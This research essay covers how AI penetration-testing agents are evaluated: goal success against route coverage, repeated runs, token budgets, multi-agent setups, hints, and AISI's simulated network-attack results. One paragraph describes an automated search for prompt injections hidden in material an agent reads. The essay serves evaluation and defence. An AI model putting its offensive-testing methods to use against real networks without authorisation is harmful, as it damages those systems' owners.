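The same agent can score 2, 3 or 4, and no rule would let it find all five routes. Its score can't be lower than 2, because the closed steps eventually form a fix set and the smallest fix set on this network has two steps. An evaluator should therefore publish the rule and compare the agent's score with the highest score possible under it. The third rule preserves the most alternatives here, but the evaluator must already know the routes to apply it.

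The rule can also affect less capable agents differently. Suppose an agent can break into the web server but not the gateway. If it finds ace and the evaluator closes a, the agent fails the next round and scores 1. If the evaluator closes e instead, the agent can still find acf and score 2.

Two agents that find different first routes will also face different networks in the second round. Testing every agent on the same set of variants, each with a different step closed, would make the comparison fairer. The seven-step network would have seven variants, all solvable because no single step lies on every route. This would show how well an agent copes with losing any one step, but it wouldn't count every route the agent can find.

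Both methods take more work than a single run. For every change, the evaluator has to repair the network and confirm that the repair blocks the intended step and no others. The evaluator also has to repeat any failed round, because the agent may have failed by chance. On three of the web challenges, the agents that Wiz Research and Irregular tested captured the flag in 30 to 60 per cent of runs. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success will fail five independent runs in a row about 17 per cent of the time.

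The idea goes back at least to Schwartz's thesis, which suggests patching the parts of the network that an agent exploited and then repeating the process. Ngo's program for Active Directory follows a similar cycle on a graph.

Huang and Zhu (2024), in *PenHeal*, simulated the repairs with a prompt. After their GPT-4 agent exploited a vulnerability, they gave it a list of the vulnerabilities it had already found and told it to attack the system as if they did not exist. They tested it on Metasploitable2, a deliberately insecure machine on which they counted ten types of vulnerability. Over three runs, the agent found an average of 5.67 types with this instruction. Without it, the average was only 1.67, because the agent tended to repeat the same attacks even after marking them as complete.

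This is the most direct evidence here that an objective can change coverage, since the rest of the agent stayed the same. But it comes from one machine and an old model, and Huang and Zhu counted types of vulnerability rather than routes. Prompting an agent to treat a weakness as absent is also less reliable than repairing it, because the agent can ignore the prompt or rely on access it gained through that weakness. But a prompt takes almost no effort, so an evaluator could use prompts to look for further routes and make repairs only to check them.

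*PI-Hunter* (2026) uses temporary repairs in a search for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Whenever the search finds one, a language model chooses a repair, and the search restarts on the repaired agent. This keeps the search from rediscovering the easiest injections and pushes it towards less obvious ones. If the repair only blacklists one malicious instruction, other attacks through the same document remain possible, whereas isolating the document blocks them all, including any the search hasn't found yet.

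No published study appears to have repaired a live network each time an AI penetration-testing agent succeeded and counted how many more routes the agent found.

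## What repeated runs and larger budgets add

An evaluator who leaves the network unrepaired can still look for more routes by running the agent again. A language model's output is partly random, so a second run may take a different route. With repetition, goal success soon approaches 100 per cent, while cumulative coverage, the share of reference routes that at least one run found, may keep rising for dozens of runs.

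### How the two scores grow

Let pᵢ be the chance that a single run finds route i, on a network with n viable routes. One run misses that route with probability 1 − pᵢ, and k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The agent fails to reach the goal only if every run misses every route, so its chance of goal success over k runs is

G(k) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Expected cumulative coverage is the average, over all routes, of the chance that at least one run finds the route:

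C(k) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The table applies both formulas to a network with three routes, which a single run finds with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05.

| Runs | Goal success | Cumulative coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 35% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 54% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 76% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 93% |

The rarest route hardly affects goal success. Without it, a single run would still reach the goal 84 per cent of the time, because the easy route accounts for nearly all of that success. But coverage gives each route equal weight. After ten runs, coverage is still about 24 points short of 100 per cent, and the rarest route accounts for 20 of those points. The evaluator would need 45 runs to have a 90 per cent chance of finding that route.

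An improvement to the agent can therefore raise one score and leave the other almost unchanged. If a developer raised the agent's chance on the easy route from 80 to 90 per cent, goal success in one run would rise to 92 per cent, but coverage after ten runs would stay the same. Raising the chance on the rarest route from 5 to 10 per cent would add less than one point to goal success in one run but more than eight points to coverage after ten runs.

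Coverage in a single run also does not predict coverage after many. On a target with three routes, an agent that finds one route 90 per cent of the time and never finds the other two averages 30 per cent coverage per run, the same as an agent with a 30 per cent chance of finding each route. After ten runs, the first agent has covered 33 per cent of the routes on average and the second 97 per cent.

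### Where the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that runs are independent and that a given route's chance of being found is the same in every run. The formula for goal success also assumes that finding one route does not change the chance of finding another in the same run. The coverage formula does not need this assumption because it averages the chances of finding each route, and that average is the same whether or not the finds are linked.

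An agent that stops at its first success violates the assumption within a run. It never finds more than one route, so its chance of reaching the goal is the sum of the pᵢ. That sum is 1.05 in the example, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the example's agent must sometimes continue after its first success.

Failures can also come in clusters. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reports 400 attacks on a machine with three vulnerable services. The small open model qwen2.5-coder broke into the services in 44, 42 and 79 per cent of its 100 runs respectively. If those successes were independent, it should have broken into at least one service in 93 per cent of runs, but it did so in only 79 per cent. In 20 of the 21 runs where it broke into none, it stopped within three rounds and so missed all three services. An evaluator should therefore measure the single-run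 goal success rate, G(1), directly rather than calculate it from the per-service rates, and then use 1 − (1 − G(1))ᵏ for k runs.

Blind spots that all the runs share distort the coverage estimate more. If the agent lacks a tool that a route requires, pᵢ is zero for that route, and more runs won't find it. A condition shared by a batch of runs can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent always finds a route with one wording of the prompt and never finds it with four others. Its average chance across the five wordings is 20 per cent, so the formula gives an 89 per cent chance of finding the route in ten runs. But if the evaluator picks one wording at random and uses it for all ten, the chance is still 20 per cent.

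In a related task, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, scanned the source code of Pillow, a widely used image library, ten times with the same setup. Ordinary software first selected 8,115 suspicious places in the code, and the language model GPT-5 mini then judged each one. The model reported an average of 134 locations per run and 243 different locations across all ten runs. Only 56 appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one.

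A second run added 32 new locations on average, and a third added 18. If each of the 243 locations had been equally easy to report, the second run would have added about 60. Three runs recovered 76 per cent of the ten-run total, and five recovered 86 per cent.

The repeated runs were less thorough than these figures suggest. Developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, but the selection software had passed only five of them to the model. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four. Repetition raised recall of the known vulnerabilities from about 5 to 19 per cent, but could not have raised it above 24 per cent. Wu and colleagues did not confirm the other reported locations by running attacks, so some may be false. A penetration-testing agent could have a similar limit if, for instance, its first scan always missed a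 machine.

An agent may also succeed repeatedly by exploiting the same vulnerability. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on mobile applications, gave each agent two independent attempts under each set of conditions. Both attempts succeeded in 44 cases, and in 42 of those they exploited the same vulnerability. The second success showed that the agent was reliable but rarely added to coverage.

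### Pooled findings and pooled mistakes

False reports also accumulate over repeated runs. Conde and colleagues pooled the findings from three runs of each EthiBench setup and scored them as one report, using the same one-to-one matching as before.

Pooling nearly doubled recall for Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from about a quarter of the known vulnerabilities to about half, based on the estimate given earlier. Its precision stayed fairly high, and it had the best pooled F0.5 of all nine setups. PentAGI with the same model also gained recall, but its precision fell so far that its pooled F0.5 was lower than its average for a single run.

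Two invented agents show how this can happen. The reference contains 100 vulnerabilities, and each agent finds more of them when the evaluator pools three runs.

| Agent | Real findings | False reports | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, one run | 25 | 1 | 40% | 61% |
| Cautious, three runs pooled | 48 | 3 | 64% | 79% |
| Noisy, one run | 40 | 20 | 50% | 59% |
| Noisy, three runs pooled | 55 | 60 | 51% | 49% |

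The noisy agent's real findings overlap between runs, while its false reports accumulate. F1 rises slightly because it weights the extra recall more heavily than F0.5 does, but F0.5 falls by ten points. Conde and colleagues found the same pattern overall, with pooling improving every setup's F1, even PentAGI's. On two of the three applications, though, F1 also fell for PentAGI with Sonnet.

The scoring method may exaggerate the problem. Duplicates of a real finding do not lower precision, but repeated false reports might. A false report matches nothing on the list, so the method cannot detect when two false reports describe the same mistake, and it may count that mistake once for every run.

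Keeping only findings that appear in at least two runs can remove false reports, but it also removes rare discoveries. In the three-route example, ten runs have a 40 per cent chance of finding the rarest route at least once, but only a 9 per cent chance of finding it at least twice. Repeating each reported attack on a restored network is slower, but it can confirm a route that was found in only one run.

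### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can also give each run a larger budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the company Irregular to measure the effect on attack tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. At the higher limit, an average run cost about $10.

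A larger budget changes the pᵢ. If a route takes 20 million tokens to complete, an agent limited to 10 million per run cannot complete it, however often it tries. If the agent could complete a route quickly but usually overlooks it, several short runs may be a better use of the same money than one long run.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared these two ways of spending a fixed number of tokens. Splitting the budget between several attempts helped most on written questions and least on tasks where the environment keeps changing as the model acts. Penetration testing is one of those tasks, and each new run has to repeat the early break-ins before it can explore further. But the controlled part of the study covered programming, mathematics and medicine, so the result may not hold for attacks on networks. In the tests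 where models received feedback, each attempt ended at the first correct answer, so those tests show how budget affects goal success but not coverage.

In EthiBench, Claude Code recorded the time of each finding, and Conde and colleagues plotted how the findings accumulated. On average, the number of real findings and the number of different weakness types both grew at a roughly steady rate on all three applications. This suggests that many runs ended before the agent had run out of things to find. False reports arrived much less evenly. In one run on paygoat, they increased rapidly in the second half while real findings levelled off, so the extra time mostly added false reports for the client to check.

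Extra budget helps only if the agent uses it. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, GPT-4o-mini reached the limit of 25 rounds in 72 of its 100 runs. In 23 of those 72, it had not yet broken into every service, so a higher limit might have helped. qwen2.5-coder declared the attack complete too early in 52 runs, which a higher limit would not have changed.

### Several agents at once

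An evaluator can also run several agents together and let them coordinate, instead of running one agent repeatedly. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) compared five ways to organise the work. They built ten small web services and ten small compiled programs as targets, each with one planted vulnerability. They tested all five approaches on every target with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2), once with the source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs. A finding counted as confirmed only if the agent demonstrated a working attack.

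| Structure | Vulnerability confirmed | Cost per confirmed finding | Median time to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 | 53 seconds |
| Three independent agents, best result kept | 64.2% | $0.143 | 112 seconds |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 45.8% | $0.212 | 98 seconds |
| A planner that directs specialists | 36.7% | $0.115 | 111 seconds |
| A planner with a second branch | 51.7% | $0.155 | 169 seconds |

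David and Gervais conclude that broader coordination can improve coverage (the share of targets solved), but that no structure is best once cost, delay and the difficulty of confirming an attack also count. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion about coordination itself, because the most successful structure had none. Its three agents never communicated, which amounted to running a single agent three times. The planner that directed specialists did worst, probably because it tested only its first guess.

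The three independent agents confirmed 16 more vulnerabilities than the single agent over 120 runs each. Based on the costs in the table, each extra vulnerability cost about 47 cents, eight times the single agent's average. That is still cheap, but most targets had fewer than 40 lines of code, and the cost and delay would be much larger on a real network.

Three agents also gained less than independence would predict. Without the source code, one agent succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. With the same chance on every target, three agents would succeed in 70 per cent, but they succeeded in 53 per cent. With the source code, the prediction is 97 per cent and the result was 75 per cent. The targets varied in difficulty, so repetition helped more on some than on others. On four of the compiled programs, no structure confirmed the vulnerability in any of 120 runs. In 49 of the 60 runs on these programs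 with source code, the agents named the right type of weakness but could not demonstrate an attack. More copies of the same agents would probably have failed in the same way.

Each target had only one vulnerability, so the study cannot show which structure would find the most routes on one network. For that task, keeping only the best of three results would be a poor rule because it would discard any route that appeared only in the other two.

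### What a score must state

The same ten runs can produce very different coverage scores, depending on how they are summarised. In the three-route example, the average run finds 35 per cent of the routes, the best run finds about 65 per cent, and the ten together find 76 per cent. A client can expect the average score from one test and the combined score from a campaign of ten. The best run's score is harder to justify, because nobody knows in advance which run it will be. An evaluator who publishes the combined score should also publish the false reports from all ten runs.

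A score is more reliable when it is based on more runs. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, with a limit of 100 million tokens, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across the ten. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 per cent. AISI later reported six successes in ten for a newer version of the same model. Chance could explain that difference, although the newer version also completed an attack on a second network that no model had completed before.

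The budget should include every limit that could end a run, and AISI asks evaluators to publish limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. A curve of score against budget is more informative than a single figure, provided every point on it uses the same number of runs. On AISI's chart for the 32-step attack, some models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. The fairest way to compare agents with different costs is to give each the same total budget and divide it into whatever number of runs suits that agent.

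The evaluator must also state what carries over from one run to the next. An agent that remembers its earlier routes can avoid repeating them, so ten runs with memory are closer to one long run than to ten independent ones. Conde and colleagues recommend testing agents with and without memory but tested them only without it. Information can also carry over by accident. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, an attack tool kept its results between runs, and 398 of the 400 runs reused them. The reuse apparently shortened each run by only a few seconds, but on a larger network, saved results could point an agent to a route it had not found for itself. If the evaluator repairs the network between runs, as in sequential blocking, the evaluator must report this with the score, because the later runs face a different network.

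The stopping rule should specify whether a run ends at the first success, when the agent declares that it has finished, or when the budget runs out, and what happens to runs that break down. In the same 400-run study, overloaded servers cut short 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's 100 runs, and an earlier draft of the paper wrongly described these failures as refusals by the model. Claude broke into the web service in 84 per cent of its first 50 runs and 54 per cent of its last 50, so stopping after 50 runs would have produced a much higher score than completing all 100.

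## Whether coverage and goal-reaching are separate capabilities

An agent that reaches the goal but reports only one route may be unable to find the others, or it may have stopped looking. A better prompt might get it to keep looking, but an agent that lacks the skill might need new tools or more training. The distinction also matters to an evaluator who has only a goal score and wants to know how well it predicts coverage.

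### Three hypotheses

Under the single-skill hypothesis, coverage and goal-reaching scores both measure the same ability to attack networks. If so, agents should rank in the same order on both scores, and a change that improves one score should improve the other.

Under the two-skill hypothesis, an agent can be good at completing a chain of steps but poor at surveying the alternatives, or the reverse. Some pairs of agents should then rank in opposite orders on the coverage and goal-reaching scores, even if every agent uses its whole budget.

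Under the early-stopping hypothesis, coverage and goal-reaching depend on the same skill, but agents differ in whether they continue after their first success. Their rankings on the two measures may therefore differ when they are free to stop. If the evaluator makes every agent continue, the rankings should agree.

Suppose a network has five routes that share no steps. An agent notices n of these routes and tries them one at a time, with the same chance s of completing each. Its chance of reaching the goal is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If it tries every route it noticed, its average coverage is ns/5. If it stops at its first success, its average coverage is a fifth of its chance of reaching the goal. The table compares three invented agents.

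| Agent | Routes noticed | Chance of completing each | Goal success | Coverage if it stops at first success | Coverage if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 1 | 90% | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| Surveyor | 5 | 40% | 92% | 18% | 40% |
| All-rounder | 5 | 90% | Almost 100% | 20% | 90% |

The three agents would look similar to an evaluator who ended every run at the first success. If the runs continued, the all-rounder's coverage would be five times the executor's.

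Arithmetic also links the two scores. An agent that never reaches the goal has zero coverage, and average coverage per run can't exceed goal success. Weak agents will therefore score badly on both, whichever hypothesis is true. Dividing coverage by goal success removes some of this link, because it gives the average coverage of successful runs. For agents that continue, that average is 20 per cent for the executor, 43 per cent for the surveyor and 90 per cent for the all-rounder.

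### Incalmo: taking one asset or all of them

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of score on the same attacks, using critical assets instead of routes. An asset is either a store of data to copy or a machine to take over completely. The researchers built 40 practice networks, each with 22 to 50 machines and 2 to 48 critical assets. They designed ten by hand, including one based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, and generated the other 30 with a program.

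In Incalmo, a language model plans the attack by choosing among five kinds of task: scanning, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. Conventional programs then carry out the tasks. The model can also query an attack-graph service, which uses what Incalmo has discovered so far to list possible paths to a given machine.

Each system had five trials on each network, with a limit of 75 minutes per trial. Let A be the set of critical assets on a network, and let Gₜ be the set of assets that the system took in trial t. Singer and colleagues define three measures:

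- Success is 1 if |Gₜ| ≥ 1 in at least one trial, and 0 otherwise.
- Reliability is the number of trials in which |Gₜ| ≥ 1.
- TotalAcquisition is |G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ G₅| / |A|, the share of assets taken in at least one trial.

TotalAcquisition measures cumulative coverage as the share of assets taken in at least one trial. Suppose a network has ten databases and the system takes one in each of five trials. If it takes the same database every time, TotalAcquisition is 10 per cent. If it takes a different one every time, the score is 50 per cent, although the system still took only 10 per cent of the assets in each trial.

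The table gives the results for Incalmo with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Result | Networks (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Took an asset in at least one trial | 37 |
| Took an asset in all five trials | 28 |
| Took at least half the assets over five trials | 21 |
| Took every asset over five trials | 9 |

On 16 networks, Incalmo succeeded but took less than half the assets in five attempts. Taking every asset is harder than taking one, so this gap alone does not show that coverage is a separate skill. If an agent had an independent 50 per cent chance of taking each of seven assets, it would take at least one 99 per cent of the time and all seven less than 1 per cent of the time.

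The logs Singer and colleagues examined are better evidence. In some trials, the planner took one asset and stopped. In many trials, it could have queried the attack-graph service for more paths but did not. The researchers suspect that language models' training data contains few examples of people using attack graphs this way, and they suggest further training.

This looks like early stopping, but the instructions may have encouraged it. Singer and colleagues give the example of a prompt to try to copy data out of a network. A planner could reasonably stop after one database, and Incalmo ends the trial when the planner declares that it has finished. The time limit may also have cut some trials short, since the slowest attacks that took every asset needed about 70 of the 75 minutes allowed.

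Incalmo took nothing on three networks because its planner surveyed them poorly. The planner had to scan once from outside and again from a machine it had taken over, because a scan from inside shows machines that can't be seen from outside. It seemed not to account for this. Singer and colleagues think fixing the fault would improve both Success and TotalAcquisition.

They also removed parts of Incalmo and tested the result on ten networks with ten language models. Without the five ready-made tasks, no model took any assets, though each could still query the attack graph. With the tasks but without the graph and the record of discoveries, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with the full system. Both scores therefore required the ability to carry out steps, and help with surveying also improved goal success.

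The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less likely to stop. Taking many assets also differs from finding many routes. Most of the 40 networks have only one successful attack path, so an agent could take every asset without finding a second route to any of them.

### Telling the agent where to look

AgentCyberRange, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, repeats the same tasks with hints, which gives some evidence on whether agents fail at finding weaknesses or at exploiting them. One part contains the 110 web vulnerabilities described earlier. The other contains eight company-like networks with 156 machines, of which only 43 belong to the intended attack chains. Agents had up to 150 steps per web application and 500 per network, and never more than two hours. The prompts told them not to stop after one finding and to take over as many machines as they could.

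An agent without hints received only the starting addresses. At the next hint level, web agents also learned which web addresses were vulnerable, and network agents received a map of the network. At the highest level, web agents learned the type of each vulnerability, while network agents learned the names of flaws or details such as where to find a leaked password. The table shows the average results for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex over three runs.

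| Hints | Web vulnerabilities exploited | Network targets taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Locations or map | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Locations or map, plus details of the weaknesses | 33.0% | 46.3% |

On the web tasks, giving the agent the locations of the vulnerabilities doubled the score, and adding their type made almost no difference. Finding the right page was therefore a large part of the difficulty. But even with both hints, GPT-5.5 failed on two-thirds of the vulnerabilities, so exploiting them was a large part too.

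On the networks, the map made almost no difference, while details of the weaknesses added about 14 percentage points. These details often identified which machine to attack as well as how to attack it, so the gain could come from either. Liu and colleagues call this part post-exploitation, which normally means what an attacker does after gaining a foothold. But the agent first had to break into the entry machine, so a low score may reflect failure at that step.

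Dividing each model's score without hints by its score with locations would estimate the fraction of vulnerabilities it could exploit that it also found unaided, if the locations removed the problem of finding vulnerabilities and changed nothing else. The table gives this ratio for all six models.

| Model | No hints | Locations given | First score as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 50% |
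| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 71% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 56% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about equally well without hints, but GPT-5.5 did much better when both were given the locations of the vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 seems better at exploiting vulnerabilities, while Opus 4.7 found a larger share of the ones it could exploit. GPT-5.5 ranks first by score with locations but fifth by the ratio, which gives some support to the two-skill hypothesis.

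The ratios are rough because each score averages only three runs, and a lucky set of runs with hints would make a model look worse at finding vulnerabilities. The locations may also have helped in other ways. An agent that no longer has to explore can use more of its 150 steps for exploitation. Agents could also end a run whenever they thought they had finished, so part of the gain could come from the list of locations acting as a checklist that kept them from stopping early.

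The hints also barely changed how the models ranked. On the web tasks, 13 of the 14 pairs of models that did not tie without hints stayed in the same order with full hints. On the networks, all 15 pairs did. The models that led on web tasks without hints also led on the networks. This supports the idea of a single general ability. However, Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to attack, and this may have raised its network scores.

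### Searching broadly to reach one goal

Early stopping can't explain why an agent never reaches its goal. Tung and colleagues tested two existing tools on the 46-machine network of a Singaporean military exercise before building AEGIS, their system for generating attack paths. The tools were Cochise, which specialises in attacks that cross several machines, and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three runs of 2 to 5.5 hours.

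Cochise never got into the network. It dismissed possible attacks without trying them when a version number didn't match, and it kept working on minor weaknesses in one web server instead of examining other machines. OpenHands got in every time but never moved to a second machine. It lost its connection eight times over the three runs, and each time it repeated the original break-in instead of setting up a more stable connection. It also scanned only one part of the internal network.

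Tung and colleagues say that skilled testers usually look broadly before committing to one approach, whereas these agents searched narrowly. If so, the narrow search lowered goal success as well as coverage, because an agent with only one idea fails if that idea doesn't work.

This is weak evidence for a separate surveying skill. Tung and colleagues describe the study as formative. They relied on their own experience to judge what an expert would have done, rather than giving human testers the same network and information. Infrastructure problems also ended the runs, so longer runs might have gone further.

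AEGIS separates surveying from carrying out the attack. With administrator access, it lists the software on every machine and searches for published attacks on it. It then tries each attack in isolation and uses a tree search to combine the ones that work into a path to the operator's goal. AEGIS found and carried out a path to the domain controller, the machine that manages the network's accounts. The other two tools, Cochise and OpenHands, did not come close to reaching it. But AEGIS had inside information that they lacked, and it used a different language model, so the comparison does not show how much the broader search helped.

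*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, which introduces PentestGPT v2, provides a more controlled test. Two of its researchers analysed 200 failed runs by earlier agents and attributed 42 per cent of the failures to missing tools or knowledge, and 58 per cent to poor planning and record-keeping. The planning failures included committing too early to one line of attack and exploring without ever attacking.

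PentestGPT v2 therefore estimates how difficult each branch of the attack is while it works:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2L + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled so that the shortest branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for speculation to 1 for a proven attack. L is the share of the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) that is full. S is the success rate on that branch so far, adjusted so that an untried branch gets 0.5.

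Suppose the context window is 40 per cent full. A short, untried branch with a confirmed weakness (E = 0.8) has a difficulty of 0 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.24. The agent attacks this branch because its difficulty is below 0.3. The longest branch, based on speculation and with three failed attempts (S = 0.2), has a difficulty of 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.75. The agent gathers more information before attacking this one because its difficulty is above 0.6. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the language model decides what to do. The agent abandons a branch if it has had several attempts and its difficulty exceeds 0.8. When choosing its next branch, the agent favours promising ones but gives a bonus to those it has tried least.

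The researchers started with a basic agent using GPT-5.2 and added one component at a time. The table gives the best of three trials.

| Version | Web challenges solved (of 104) | Single machines fully controlled (of 13) | GOAD machines taken (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty-guided search as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With structured memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

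Better tools helped most on the XBEN web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, and did not help on GOAD, the practice network that Happe and Cito used. Difficulty-guided search then improved all three results. The complete system explored an average of 7.8 branches per single machine, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and moved on after about five steps instead of twelve.

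Surveying can therefore improve goal success. But the new search procedure ends when the agent reaches its goal, so the agent uses other branches only to replace a route that fails. An agent could explore eight branches, complete one, and score no higher on route coverage than an agent that guessed correctly at the start.

A change that improves an agent's surveying could also make it worse at completing a difficult chain, because with a fixed budget, time spent on alternatives can't be spent persisting with one route. PentestGPT v2 failed on one of the 13 machines because the attack required it to work out an undocumented game protocol. It identified the right service, failed three times and abandoned the branch.

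### Whether the same agents lead on both scores

The single-skill hypothesis can be tested by comparing how two scores rank the same agents. Let A be the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Leaving out ties, their agreement is

γ = (A − D) / (A + D)

A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no overall tendency to agree, and −1 means a complete reversal.

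The published totals from Incalmo's evaluation allow only one such comparison. With Sonnet 4, Incalmo beat ExpertPromptShell, a simpler agent, on both Success and TotalAcquisition. ExpertPromptShell took at least one asset on three networks, but never more than 24 per cent of a network's assets. Even if the two scores were unrelated, two agents would have a 50 per cent chance of ranking in the same order on both, so this result is weak evidence that they are related.

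*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* has results for more agents. Each XBEN challenge has one flag, so the XBEN score measures goal success. The number of machines compromised on GOAD is a crude measure of asset coverage. The first of two experiments ran five existing systems with four models each. The second replaced Cochise with PentestGPT v2 and used three newer models, each with and without extended reasoning. The table compares systems that used the same model in the same reasoning mode.

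| Comparison of XBEN and GOAD | Same order | Opposite order | Tied | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five earlier systems | 11 | 9 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Four earlier systems and PentestGPT v2 | 40 | 2 | 18 | 0.90 |
| The same, without PentestGPT v2 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 0.78 |

Cochise accounts for most of the apparent contradiction between the two experiments. It was involved in seven of the nine reversals in the first experiment. Its developers built it for Active Directory, which GOAD is based on, so it led on GOAD but did only moderately well on XBEN. This is evidence that specialised knowledge matters, not that Cochise is better at surveying alternatives.

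Changing the model has a more consistent effect. All five earlier systems solved more XBEN challenges with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and each compromised exactly one more machine on GOAD. In the second experiment, extended reasoning raised the XBEN score in all 15 combinations of system and model. It raised the GOAD result in seven of these and lowered it in none. These results are the best evidence here for a general ability that improves both kinds of score.

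The evidence is still limited because XBEN and GOAD differ in more than scoring. XBEN consists of short web attacks, while GOAD requires long attacks across a Windows network. No system took more than four of GOAD's five machines, and most took one or two, which accounts for many of the ties. An agent can also take several machines by following a single chain, so the GOAD score partly measures depth.

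These results make it unlikely that coverage and goal-reaching are strictly a single skill, but they also suggest that better models usually score higher on both. Early stopping probably explains part of the remaining difference. It can't explain all of it, because agents that Conde and colleagues told to find everything still missed more than half of the known vulnerabilities in a typical run.

### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

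To decide between the hypotheses, an evaluator could tell the same agents, in separate runs on the same networks, either to reach the database or to find every route to it. Every run would have the same budget and start from a freshly restored network. The evaluator would record both goal success and route coverage for every run, and would not end a run at the first success.

An agent told to find every route may still finish early, so the experiment needs a third condition. The agent again has to find every route, but the framework does not let it finish while it has budget left. If the agent declares that it is done, the framework reports the remaining budget and prompts it to look for another route. The table shows how the agents' ranking on coverage should compare with their ranking on goal success under each hypothesis.

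| Hypothesis | When agents may stop | When agents must continue |
|---|---|---|
| Single skill | Same order | Same order |
| Early stopping | Orders may differ | Same order |
| Two skills | Orders may differ | Orders differ |

The right-hand column separates the two-skill hypothesis from the others. The middle column can then distinguish a single skill from early stopping, but only if some agents stop after their first success and others continue. If they all stopped, coverage would follow goal success. The difference between an agent's coverage in the two columns would show how much coverage it lost by stopping.

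The test networks must have several confirmed routes, including some that share no steps. They should also be hard enough that agents often fail, because the evaluator can't rank agents by goal success if they all score 100 per cent. The budget must leave agents time to look for a second route after finding the first, so the evaluator should compare them at several budgets. Otherwise, an agent could appear better at finding every route just because it is faster.

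Two further tests would measure the proposed skills more directly. In one, the agent would describe as many routes as it could without completing them, and the evaluator would check them against the reference graph. In the other, the evaluator would give the agent a list of the routes to carry out. If the two-skill hypothesis is right, some agents would do well on one test and badly on the other, and the two results together should predict coverage better than either alone.

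The number of agents matters as much as the number of runs. If two scores were unrelated and had no ties, three agents would still rank in the same order on both one time in six. With five agents, this would happen one time in 120.

None of the evaluations in this section tested the same agents under both instructions, to find every route and to reach one goal. Liu and colleagues asked only for breadth, and PentestGPT v2 stops when it reaches its goal. Huang and Zhu came closest by testing one agent with and without an instruction to ignore vulnerabilities it had already found, but they did not count routes.

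A partial version would be easy to run, because Singer and colleagues have published Incalmo and its 40 networks. An evaluator could tell the planner to take one asset in half the trials and every asset in the other half. Five trials per network for each instruction would make 400 trials. The most expensive original trial cost about 15 dollars in model fees, so at that price the experiment would cost at most about 6,000 dollars per model. It would show how far the instruction explains Incalmo's missing assets, but most of these networks have too few alternative paths to test route coverage.

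## What each score says about misuse and about defence

Until someone runs such an experiment, an evaluator can't assume that an agent with high goal success also has good coverage. The right score depends on the decision it will inform. A government may want to know whether criminals could use a new model to break into companies, while a company may want to know whether the same model would find the vulnerabilities in its own network. Official assessments of misuse mostly measure goal success.

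### What official tests measure

AISI tests models on two simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, contains the 32-step attack described earlier, which runs from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that people would need about 20 hours for it. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The table shows how often models completed each attack, including the results from May 2026 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

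| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

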